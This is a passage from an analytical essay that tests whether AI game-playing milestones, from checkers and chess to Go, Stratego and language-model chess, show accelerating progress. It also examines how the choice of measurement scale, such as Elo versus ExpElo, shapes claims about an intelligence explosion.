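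Backgammon contradicts only the ranking by game-tree size. Its game tree is larger than that of chess, but TD-Gammon played nearly as well as the best human players several years before Deep Blue's win. TD-Gammon lost a match to the former world champion Bill Robertie by 40 points to 39.

Arimaa is a board game designed in 2002 to be hard for computers. It uses a chess set, but a player can take up to four steps with her pieces in one turn, which gives her about 17,000 options. Programs beat the best human players in 2015.

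Arimaa has no more possible positions than chess, which programs had already mastered when Arimaa was released in 2002. If the number of positions tracked difficulty, programs should have mastered Arimaa almost immediately, but they took 13 years. Game-tree complexity implies that they should have mastered it after Go, but they did so the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The comparison with Go is not very strong, since the years are close together and Go has the larger tree if its games last 211 turns. The date for Arimaa is also hard to interpret because a new game has few expert players and few people writing programs for it.

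Nim shows that a game with an enormous number of positions can be trivial to play perfectly. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose there are 100 piles of 99 objects. Each pile can contain any number from 0 to 99, so there are 100^100 = 10^200 positions, more than in Go. The second player can win by pairing up the piles and copying each of her opponent's moves in the other pile of the pair.

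When the piles are unequal, the winning rule is to write their sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two objects from the pile of three changes 011 to 001, so it is a winning move. A computer can apply this rule to any number of piles almost instantly.

The number of positions in a game does not show whether it has a mathematical shortcut, so excluding Nim because it has one would require information beyond that count. Gomoku's threats were also a shortcut, though a less complete one.

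The number of positions and the size of the game tree do not predict very well which games computers can solve. Heule and Rothkrantz looked at eight games that researchers solved between 1980 and 2003. The first was qubic, which is played on a 4-by-4-by-4 cube and has 10^30 positions and a game tree of 10^34. The last was awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, with 10^12 positions and a game tree of 10^32. Awari is smaller by both counts, but its solution covers 889 billion positions, while qubic's covers 2,929.

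Heule and Rothkrantz conclude that a game's solvability depends on whether known techniques can reduce the solution to a manageable size. This fits the eight games better than the counts do, but it doesn't help much with forecasting, because finding out how far the techniques will reduce a solution takes a lot of work. Awari was also solved late partly because of a lack of interest. Allis wrote in 1994 that two terabytes of disk space would be enough to solve it, but that nobody considered it a high priority.

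### What else makes a game hard

Irpan quotes a passage that cites the number of possible positions in Go and concludes that "This complexity is what makes Go hard for computers to play". Allis had given a different explanation in 1994, based on how human players use patterns. They recognise patterns to narrow the roughly 250 legal moves to a few worth considering, and to judge which groups of stones are strong and which are in danger.

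Judging a position is much harder for a Go program than for a chess program. Programs that cannot search to the end of a game have to stop somewhere and estimate who is ahead. In chess, adding up the values of the remaining pieces gives a useful first estimate, since a player who is a rook ahead will usually win. In Go, the stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it.

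Chess and checkers programs also lacked pattern knowledge, but they could compensate for much of this by searching deeply. Tinsley recognised checkers positions whose value a program could discover only by searching 50 or more turns ahead, yet Chinook could challenge him by searching about 20. Deep search did not help enough in Go. The leading programs played like weak club players, and Allis thought a beginner could learn to beat them in a few hundred games. Large prizes were available and strong players had written two leading programs, so a lack of money or expertise does not explain the poor results.

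Go programs improved when developers began judging positions with Monte Carlo methods, which play many games from a position to the end, partly at random, and count how often each side wins. Hsu dates this breakthrough to between 2004 and 2012. In 2008, programs ranked one to four grades below amateur 1 dan, the first expert grade. By 2011, they had reached amateur 3 dan. Faster computers probably contributed, but the number of possible positions in Go did not change.

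Hidden information can make even a small game difficult. With all four hands face up, a bridge deal has fewer than 10^17 positions, which is fewer than checkers. In 1994, programs could already solve such deals by exhaustive search, but with the hands hidden, the best programs played at amateur level at best. They were particularly weak at inferring other players' cards from their bids. Allis named bridge and Go as the games in which humans would stay ahead for at least another decade.

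The year programs reach human parity in a game also depends on how good humans are at it. In Othello, Allis found no knowledge or skill that people had and programs lacked. In checkers, programs had to catch up with Tinsley, who hardly ever made a mistake. This may be why programs reached parity in Othello first, even though it is more complex than checkers by both measures.

The date also depends on how much work programmers do. Chinese chess is close to chess in complexity, with about 10^48 positions and a game tree of 10^150, but in 1994 its programs were further behind the best humans than chess programs were. Allis thought this was mainly because fewer researchers had worked on it. According to Hsu, Chinese chess programs reached 7 dan, a high professional grade, in 2007.

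### Where complexity did delay success

Complexity tracks difficulty better when the games are similar and programmers use the same kind of search. If a program has time to examine *N* positions before each move, and each position has *b* legal moves, it can look about log *N* / log *b* turns ahead. With ten billion positions, that is 22 turns in checkers, 6 in chess, 5 in shogi and 4 in Go. Alpha-beta search lets programs look further, but they still look less far ahead in games with more legal moves. Chinook averaged about 20 turns in checkers, and Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, about 10 in chess.

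The comparison between chess and shogi is the most convincing evidence that complexity tracks difficulty. The games have similar rules, but shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which raises the average number of legal moves per position from 35 to 92. In 2007, ten years after Deep Blue's win, developers claimed only the second professional grade for their shogi programs. A program beat a 68-year-old former champion around 2012. Less effort may explain part of this delay, as it did in Chinese chess, but shogi programs also had many more moves to search.

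Comparing board sizes within one game removes most other differences. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hsu reports that researchers solved the 6-by-6 board in 1994, 7-by-7 in 2001, 8-by-8 in 2009 and 9-by-9 in 2013. Researchers solved 6-by-6 Othello in 1993 and the standard 8-by-8 game in 2023. For Go, a solution for the 5-by-5 board appeared in 2003, and van der Werf and Winands later improved their alpha-beta program and extended the results to rectangular boards with up to 30 points, compared with 361 on the full board.

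Larger boards were solved later in all three games, but the delays were not proportional to the increase in complexity. If each Hex cell can be empty or hold either colour, going from 8-by-8 to 9-by-9 adds about eight orders of magnitude to the number of possible positions. This is a larger increase than in either of the earlier steps, but it took four years rather than seven or eight because better methods made up for the larger board. These results concern solving games, so they are only indirect evidence about when programs match human players.

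Even among games that programmers approached with alpha-beta search, the number of legal moves per turn does not always predict the order in which programs surpassed the best humans. Othello has about ten legal moves per turn and checkers fewer than three, yet Othello programs did so first. The number of moves therefore predicts the order only if the human players of each game are about equally strong and programmers have put about the same effort into each.

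Chess programs had more moves to search than checkers programs, so complexity plausibly tracks difficulty in the step from checkers to chess. This reasoning does not extend to Go, where alpha-beta search never brought programs close to the best humans. AlphaGo used neural networks trained to suggest promising moves and judge positions, along with a search that concentrated on those moves. The step from chess to Go, which most strongly suggests acceleration, coincided with this change of method.

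## What the record series of games shows

Premise 4 of the milestone argument is that the record has grown at an increasing rate. The record is the highest complexity at which AI has so far matched the best human players. Its growth rate can be calculated from a year and a complexity figure for each game. If the rate is measured in orders of magnitude per year, growth accelerates when the record's exponent rises faster in one period than in the period before.

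### Checkers, chess and Go

By number of positions, the record was 10^21 in 1994 (checkers), 10^46 in 1997 (chess) and 10^172 in 2016 (Go). The exponent rose by 25 in the first three years, or 8.3 a year, and by 126 in the next 19 years, or 6.6 a year. The step from chess to Go was five times as large as the step from checkers to chess, but it took more than six times as long, so growth slowed down. (Counting only Go's legal positions, about 10^170, lowers the later rate to 6.5.)

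Growth also slows when measured by game-tree complexity. The record rises from 10^31 to 10^123 at 30.7 orders of magnitude a year, then to 10^360 at 12.5 a year. At their usual dates and sizes, the three famous matches show deceleration on a logarithmic scale.

The result reverses if the date for the chess milestone is 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. By number of positions, growth is 2.1 orders of magnitude a year before 2006 and 12.6 after. By game-tree complexity, it is 7.7 before and 23.7 after.

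A much smaller change would reverse the result for positions. Between checkers and Go, the exponent rose by 151 in 22 years, or about 6.9 a year. At that pace, the 25 orders of magnitude from checkers to chess would take 3.6 years, so growth slows if chess comes sooner than that and accelerates if it comes later. If Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov in 1997 and won a rematch in 1998, the same three games would show acceleration. For game-tree complexity, the threshold is 6.2 years after checkers, in early 2000.

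Other estimates of the games' sizes matter less than the dates. If chess has 10^43 positions, the rate falls from 7.3 to 6.8, and if it has 10^50, the rate falls from 9.7 to 6.4. Assuming longer Go games of 211 turns raises the later game-tree rate to 20.2, which is still below the earlier rate of 30.7. Checkers and chess are only three years apart, so moving either date by one year changes the first rate a great deal.

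### Adding other games

The record series should take into account every game that AI has mastered, including those less well known than checkers, chess and Go. A game sets a record only if it is more complex than every game AI mastered before it, so adding one game to the list can remove later ones from the series. The table compares the usual list with ten variations. Each rate is the average growth between consecutive records, in orders of magnitude per year.

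| Games and dates | Growth by number of positions | Direction | Growth by game-tree complexity | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers 1994, chess 1997, Go 2016 | 8.3, then 6.6 | Slows down | 30.7, then 12.5 | Slows down |
| Chess moved to 1998 | 6.3, then 7.0 | Speeds up | 23.0, then 13.2 | Slows down |
| Chess moved to 2006 | 2.1, then 12.6 | Speeds up | 7.7, then 23.7 | Speeds up |
| Checkers moved to 1995 | 12.5, then 6.6 | Slows down | 46.0, then 12.5 | Slows down |
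| Go games of 211 turns | 8.3, then 6.6 | Slows down | 30.7, then 20.2 | Slows down |
| Othello (1980) added | 1.1, then 6.6 | Speeds up | 3.8, then 12.5 | Speeds up |
| Backgammon (1979) added | 0.07, then 8.3, then 6.6 | Speeds up, then slows down | 5.8 | Only one rate |
| Gomoku (1992) added | 2.8 | Only one rate | 10.6, then 12.5 | Speeds up |
| Shogi (2013) added | 8.3, then 1.6, then 33.7 | Slows down, then speeds up | 30.7, then 6.4, then 44.7 | Slows down, then speeds up |
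| Arimaa (2015) added | 8.3, then 6.6 | Slows down | 30.7, then 15.5 | Slows down |
| All eight games | 8.0, then 6.4, then 2.8 | Slows down | 2.4, then 88.0 | Speeds up |

Othello has the strongest case for being added to the series. It is more complex than checkers by both measures, and programs had mastered it by 1994 at the latest. If Othello is added, checkers no longer sets a record, and growth accelerates. The 1980 date for Othello rests on a single win against the champion, but growth in the number of positions accelerates with any date up to 1994. Growth in game-tree complexity accelerates only if Othello is dated to 1991 or earlier.

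Gomoku has the opposite effect when complexity is measured by the number of positions. It has 10^105 positions and was solved by proof in 1992, so neither checkers nor chess sets a record after it. Only Go does, 24 years later, which leaves a single growth rate and no way to tell whether growth sped up or slowed down. Excluding gomoku because its threats made the proof easy would make the list depend on more than complexity.

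Arimaa affects the record series only for game-tree complexity. Its complexity of 10^402 sets the record in 2015, and Go does not exceed it in 2016, but this comparison depends on the assumed length of a Go game. If Go games last 211 turns, Go's tree has 10^506 leaves, and the record grows by 104 orders of magnitude in one year, the fastest growth in the series.

The record series shows a late surge if the shogi milestone is dated to 2013, when programs began to win matches against professionals. Some lists date it to 2017, which is too late for shogi to set a record, and the surge disappears.

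The full list fits the meaning of "record" most closely. Chess is not a record in it by either measure, so the disputed date of chess does not affect the results here. By number of positions, the record games are backgammon, Othello, gomoku and Go, and growth slows throughout. By game-tree complexity, they are backgammon, shogi and Arimaa, and growth speeds up.

The slowdown is the more robust of the two results. If the backgammon milestone is moved to the 1990s, the rate still falls, from 6.4 to 2.8. The speed-up in game-tree complexity depends on the two-year gap between shogi and Arimaa, and it disappears if the shogi milestone is dated to 2017. The full list therefore gives premise 4 little support.

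### Games after 2017

None of the eight games has more positions than Go, so the record has not risen since 2016 unless other kinds of games count. After Go, researchers turned mostly to games with hidden information, some of which also run in real time.

The newer games differ from the older ones in more than size. Robbins's *The Games AIs Play* compares fifteen games on seven characteristics, such as whether chance plays a part and whether players take turns. Checkers, chess and Go are the same on all seven. Dota 2 and StarCraft II, two video games in which players command characters or armies in real time, differ from those three on six.

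| Game | Program and year | Level reached | Conditions of play | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus, 2017 | Beat top professionals | Both players started every hand with the same number of chips | 10^161 decision points |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, 2019 | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Limits on the program's speed and on how much of the map it saw at once | Over 10^270 positions for the original StarCraft |
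| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, 2019 | Beat the world champion team | 17 of the game's 117 characters | No count of positions |
| Diplomacy | Cicero, 2022 | Top 10% of players in an online league | Short rounds of negotiation | No count that includes the messages |
| Stratego | DeepNash, 2022 | Third on an online platform | Games on that platform only | 10^115 positions, game tree of 10^535 |
| Stratego | Ataraxos, 2025 | Beat the most successful player in the game's history | Only the human could adapt between games | As above |
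| Generals.io | A program by Straka and colleagues, 2026 | Beat the two strongest players | One-on-one games only | No count of positions |

Several of these results fall short of parity with the best humans. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaStar as rivalling top professionals. AlphaStar placed above 99.8% of ranked players, but it may still have been weaker than the best few. The paper also describes Cicero as human-level at Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary language. Human-level play is a lower standard than the one Deep Blue met. OpenAI Five beat the best team, but in a reduced version of Dota 2.

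Stratego shows how much the standard matters. In this board game, two players each arrange 40 pieces and hide the pieces' types from each other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned by playing against itself and reached human-expert level without looking ahead during a game. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third on Gravon, an online platform for Stratego, which is very good but short of parity with the best.

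Ataraxos passed that standard in 2025. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-game match between the program and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. The match lasted three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

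The program cost a few thousand dollars to train, whereas earlier industrial work on Stratego had used millions of dollars' worth of computing. The game was just as complex in 2025 as in 2022, but better methods had lowered the cost, as they had in Go.

The program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, also meets the standard. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder.

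### Whether the newer games fit the series

Most of the published sizes for these games measure something different from the board game figures. The poker figure, 10^161, is the number of decision points, or situations a player can tell apart, with every possible bet counted as a separate choice. Giving both players more chips would raise it without making poker much harder. Even if it were a count of positions, it would not set a record, because the figure for Go is 10^172.

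For StarCraft, the number of possible positions depends on how many units the estimate includes. If a map is a grid of 128 by 128 squares and several units can share a square, 64 units can be arranged in about 10^270 ways, and 400 units in about 10^1686. If StarCraft II counted as mastered in 2019, complexity would have grown by 33 orders of magnitude a year since Go using the lower figure, and by 505 using the higher one.

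The game-tree complexity of Dota 2 similarly depends on how often the program acts. OpenAI Five chose from at least 8,000 possible actions about 20,000 times in a game, so the usual formula would give 8,000^20,000, or about 10^78,000. For a program that acted half as often, the formula would give only about 10^39,000, although the game would be the same. Board games don't have this problem because their rules fix what counts as a turn.

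Diplomacy's board has a limited number of positions, but a large part of the game is the messages players send each other, in which they can write whatever they like. A count of board positions leaves out those messages.

Of these games, only Stratego is easy to add to the series, because its players take turns on a board. The survey of self-play methods gives 10^535 as its number of possible game states, but that figure is the size of its game tree. Stratego has about 10^115 positions, fewer than Go, so adding it doesn't change the record for number of positions.

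Record game-tree complexity rose from 10^360 with Go to 10^535 with Stratego nine years later, or 19.4 orders of magnitude a year. That is faster than the 12.5 a year from chess to Go if chess is dated to 1997, but slower than the 23.7 a year if chess is dated to 2006. If Go games last 211 turns, Stratego adds only 29 orders of magnitude, or 3.2 a year, and growth slows sharply whichever date is used for chess.

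Stratego is hard because of its hidden information, which neither count measures. Sokota and colleagues point out that a poker player can hold one of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways. Earlier methods for handling hidden information needed more computation as the number of possibilities grew, so they worked for poker but failed for Stratego. A series based on the amount of hidden information would suit poker and Stratego better, but checkers, chess and Go would all score zero on it.

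### Solved games

The dates of human parity are open to dispute, but solving a game requires a proof of its result under perfect play. The years in which researchers solved games therefore form a separate series with an exact criterion.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) dates the weak solution of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, to 1988, and that of checkers to 2007. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa claimed to have shown that Othello is a draw under perfect play. Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion positions, or roughly 10^13, while checkers has roughly 10^21 and Othello roughly 10^28. The number of positions therefore grew by 0.42 orders of magnitude a year from 1988 to 2007 and by 0.44 a year from 2007 to 2023. This is almost exactly steady exponential growth, at less than a tenth of the rate that the famous matches suggest.

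The game-tree complexity of the games in the series rises from 10^21 to 10^31 and then to 10^58. It grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the first interval and 1.7 over the second, so growth speeds up. This conclusion depends entirely on the claim about Othello, because without it the series has only one growth rate and there is nothing to compare it with.

The list of games is again the larger problem. Researchers solved qubic, with 10^30 positions, in 1980, and gomoku, with 10^105, in 1992. If the list includes these two games, Connect Four, checkers and Othello set no records. The record exponent rises by 75 in 12 years, or 6.3 a year, and then stays the same for more than three decades. Gomoku also has a larger game tree than Othello, so the record by that measure has not changed since 1992 either.

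Qubic and gomoku have features that let a proof skip most positions. Leaving them out gives a series that better tracks which games computers can solve by searching a large share of the positions. That series grows steadily in number of positions, but it is no longer a record of the most complex game solved.

Two-player poker with fixed bet sizes is a borderline case even under the exact criterion. Plomecka and colleagues describe it as "essentially weakly solved". The 2015 result was not exact, but it came so close to perfect play that a lifetime of games would not reveal the difference.

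Programs can match the best humans at a game long before anyone solves it. Checkers was solved 13 years after Chinook took the title. For Othello, the gap was 43 years, if a program first beat the champion in 1980 and the 2023 claim to have solved the game holds. Chess and Go remain unsolved.

### Different programs for different games

Chinook was designed to play only checkers, Deep Blue only chess, and AlphaGo only Go. The record series therefore follows the best specialised program of each period, and no single system's ability grew from 10^21 to 10^172. This weakens premise 3, that the record measures general AI capability. A rise could mean that AI had become more capable, or that a team had found the right method for one more game.

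AlphaZero is the best evidence for a more general improvement. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind gave AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. Within 24 hours of self-play training, it reached a superhuman level and beat a world-champion program in each game.

AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, so each network could play only one. AlphaZero adds nothing to the record series, because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol at Go. AlphaZero's advance was learning several games with one method, which a series that keeps only the most complex game cannot show.

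Later methods have extended this breadth to games with hidden information. Robbins describes Student of Games, an algorithm that plays chess, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard at a high level. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to build programs for three more games. Their program for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, won all four of its series against three world champions. Their programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, beat earlier programs, but those results do not show how they compare with the best human players.

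General game-playing programs still do poorly against specialised ones. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested general programs against leading specialised opponents. A program that combined search with learning scored at most 0.2% at chess, 0.5% at checkers, 2.7% at Othello and 1.9% on small Go boards. Another, which combined search with heuristics (rules of thumb), scored slightly higher at chess, at 5% to 7%. The specialised opponents are far stronger than any human, so these scores do not show how the general programs would do against people.

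### General language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are the most general systems that researchers have tested on these games. They have recently become much better at chess, but their published ratings remain well below those of the best humans.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) compared models with players on chess.com, where the average rating is 611 and Magnus Carlsen's is 2839. Only one of the rated models, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average player. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had newer models play 32 games each against chess programs of various strengths. They estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the website Lichess. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale, so Gemini would score about 5% against such a player.

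The two studies used different rating scales and different tests, so subtracting one rating from the other would not give a reliable rate of progress. But the improvement is too large for the difference in scales to explain.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a much smaller language model that reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster. It reads the board through a neural network that already plays chess at a near-superhuman level. Without that network, an early version's rating fell from 1782 to 514. The result is therefore evidence about combining a language model with a specialist, but little evidence of how well general models play.

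The same applies to earlier work that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes, in which a language model combined with search reached grandmaster level. Bhaskar and colleagues list that model among those trained on chess data.

Results in some simpler games are surprisingly poor. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), the strongest models played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. At Connect Four, each played ten games against an imperfect search program and won none. They lost after making 10.3 moves on average, whereas a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, at least 20 for each player.

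Connect Four has far fewer positions than chess, and researchers solved it in 1988. If complexity determined difficulty for language models, they should have mastered Connect Four long before reaching a respectable level at chess. Chess is probably easier for them than its size suggests because so much has been written about it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that weaker models made most of their illegal moves later in the game, and suggested that the models had memorised common openings.

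Success at one game is also a weak predictor of success at another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared leading models from February 2026 without tools. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. Because the models' ranking changes from game to game, a single complexity figure cannot capture these differences.

Newer models are probably stronger than these results suggest. In November 2026, Plomecka and colleagues ranked 39 models across ten games, including chess, checkers and Connect Four. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, about 197 rating points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which means an expected score of about 76% against the older model. The ratings average all ten games and compare models only with each other, so they don't show how close Gemini 4 Carbon is to the best human chess players.

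None of these results shows a general language model matching the best humans at checkers, chess or Go. On this evidence, a record series for such models alone would contain only very small games, such as tic-tac-toe, and games with a simple winning rule, such as Nim. Specialised programs had passed that stage decades before Deep Blue.

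## What acceleration means on a scale without natural units

The growth rates of the games record were in orders of magnitude per year, so they already depended on a choice of scale, which the data alone cannot settle. A suitable change of scale will turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line, or into a curve that bends up or down, without changing the order of the values. For example, if a program scores 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a test in four successive years, the scores form a straight line, but their squares curve upward and their logarithms curve downward.

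| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Yearly gains | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10, 10, 10 | Straight |
| Square of the score | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,600 | 300, 500, 700 | Bends up |
| Square root of the score | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 | Bends down |

A program that does better than another on one of these scales does better on all three. The series can take the shape of any rising curve without changing this order, if each value is relabeled with the curve's height on that date. Anyone who claims that a series accelerates therefore needs a reason for preferring one scale to the others.

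### Two ratings for the same chess program

Felten's evidence against an intelligence explosion was that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. If player A has rating *R*_A and player B has rating *R*_B, the Elo system predicts that A's average score per game will be

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%, for beginners and grandmasters alike.

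Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten answered them by describing a second rating, ExpElo, which is the exponential of the first. If a player rated *R* has an ExpElo of *S* = 10^(*R*/400), the formula becomes

*E* = *S*_A / (*S*_A + *S*_B).

A player rated 2400 has an ExpElo of 1,000,000, and a player rated 2000 has 100,000. The stronger player's expected score is 1,000,000 / 1,100,000, or 91%, as before. The two systems give the same prediction for every game, so no result could be evidence for one over the other. Felten put the historical growth of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. At that pace, a program's Elo rating rises linearly, while its ExpElo grows by a third every year and tenfold every eight years.

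Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI. The U.S. Chess Federation also divides players into classes, such as expert and master, that are each 200 Elo points wide. These facts are a good defence against the charge of picking a scale to suit his conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that Elo measures skill in equal steps, since officials may have wanted only a convenient way to group players.

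One reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players by strength, so any number assigned to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is not evidence of a general trend. Felten accepted that this was arguably correct for chess, but argued that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a program misidentifies. Liedes's objection goes a little too far even for chess, because game results show how often the stronger player wins as well as who is stronger. But Felten's straight line depends on equal winning odds corresponding to equal steps in skill, and the results don't show whether they do.

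Chess ratings also have a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. Felten estimated that she would play about half her games without a mistake (the exact figure is closer to 60%). She would do as well as a perfect opponent in those games, so she would score at least 25% overall, which puts her at most about 200 points below perfection. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would be rated around 3600. The best programs were rated 3400 to 3500 when Felten wrote in 2018, so he expected progress to level off within a few years on either scale.

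### Order, intervals and ratios

Gregory Lewis extends the problem from chess to AI as a whole in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2026. His argument relies on a standard distinction between three types of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race.
- On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C.
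- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so that multiplication makes sense. Something at 2°C is not twice as hot as something at 1°C, but 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100 kelvin.

An ordinal scale allows any change to its values that preserves their order, including changes that bend a straight line into a curve. An interval scale allows only changes of the form *y* = *mx* + *c*, with *m* positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and these keep straight lines straight. Acceleration in absolute growth therefore needs at least an interval scale, and acceleration in percentage growth needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Elo has no true zero, so percentage changes in Elo ratings are meaningless. A rise from 2000 to 2400 is 20%, but if chess officials subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same rise would be 40%.

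The harder problem is the gap between what a test measures and what people take the result to mean. Lewis splits this gap into two steps, from the score to the ability tested, and from that ability to the quality people care about. Scores can rank people even if both connections are loose. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four. But she isn't 50% better, because that would require both connections to be almost exact.

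Sometimes an ability has a natural unit. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, since speed over a short distance is very nearly what people mean by "fast". Running speed also matters in football, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer.

ExpElo is a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength would always lose, and doubling a player's strength doubles her odds against every opponent. Lewis thinks this comes close to measuring ability at a game, because being good at a game mostly means winning it, but he doubts that people mean only winning odds when they call someone good at chess. The best programs would never lose to a human, which would make them infinitely better on this scale. Much of their advantage comes from not making mistakes, and he suggests that this should not count for almost everything.

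Some scales are still better than others, because people can often compare gaps as well as values. For example, few would deny that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, so a scale that put it closer to North Korea would be a bad one. Lewis accepts this, but he argues that reading trends off a scale requires intervals that are almost exactly right.

The smaller the claimed change, the more exact the scale needs to be. A slight distortion of the scale could hide or create the slowdown from 8.3 to 6.6 orders of magnitude a year in the record for checkers, chess and Go, but only a gross distortion could create a hundredfold change in the rate.

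Better scales may come with better theory. Early thermometers had a similar problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm. Scientists arrived at a proper temperature scale by gradually improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis is less hopeful about AI, where the usual measures differ in the overall shape of their curves.

### Computing power and performance

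In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso compared computing power with performance in chess, Go and three fields of practical importance. The table gives the average performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power, and the share of the variation in performance that computing power accounted for.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
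|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

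The last two rows are the least reliable. The researchers reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but found usable figures on computing power for only five systems. They planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or implausible. The figure for BP also leaves out an opposing trend, in which finding oil with a given amount of computing power became 14 percentage points harder each year.

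Even in chess, the 88% does not separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs, because both improved over the same period. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. They base their causal claim mainly on engineering experience, which supports it better than the 88% does. For example, Deep Blue's developers estimated that making their machine ten times faster would add 200 Elo points, not far from the 242 in the table.

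Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear improvement requires exponential growth in computing power. They contrast this with the power laws that economists usually assume, in which output is proportional to some power of the input. For the two games, this contrast depends on the scale used to measure strength. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a player's winning odds by 10^(242/400), or about four. On the ExpElo scale, this is a fourfold increase in strength, so strength is proportional to computing power raised to the power of 0.6. Under this power law, exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in strength, though at a slower rate.

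The choice of scale also affects comparisons with the rest of the economy. Thompson and colleagues fitted Elo ratings as a power law of computing power and got an exponent of 0.05 for both chess and Go. Recent estimates for the effect of physical capital on national income are between 0.25 and 0.4, so they infer that an extra unit of computing power brings far less benefit than an extra unit of capital. But an exponent fitted to Elo depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent without changing the prediction for any game. With winning odds as the measure, the exponent is 0.6, which is higher than the estimates for capital. Temperature errors have a true zero, so this criticism does not apply to the weather results.

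### Linear progress as evidence against an explosion

Thorstad uses these findings against people who expect explosive growth because computers have improved so quickly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, which many readers will find implausible. Like Felten, Thorstad thinks intelligence probably responds to computing power much as performance in these fields has. If so, intelligence could grow exponentially only if hardware grew faster than exponentially.

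He expects critics to object that Elo and the other measures are only rough guides to intelligence, and invites them to propose measures that consistently show exponential growth. He thinks nobody has offered a plausible one. ExpElo shows exponential growth in chess and Go, but to defend it as a plausible measure of intelligence, its supporters would have to show that a program with four times the winning odds has four times as much of something that matters outside the game, such as the ability to design better machines.

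Changing the scale therefore weakens Thorstad's argument from performance, but it provides no evidence for an explosion. It also doesn't affect some of his other objections. For instance, he points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which limits further shrinking no matter how we measure intelligence.

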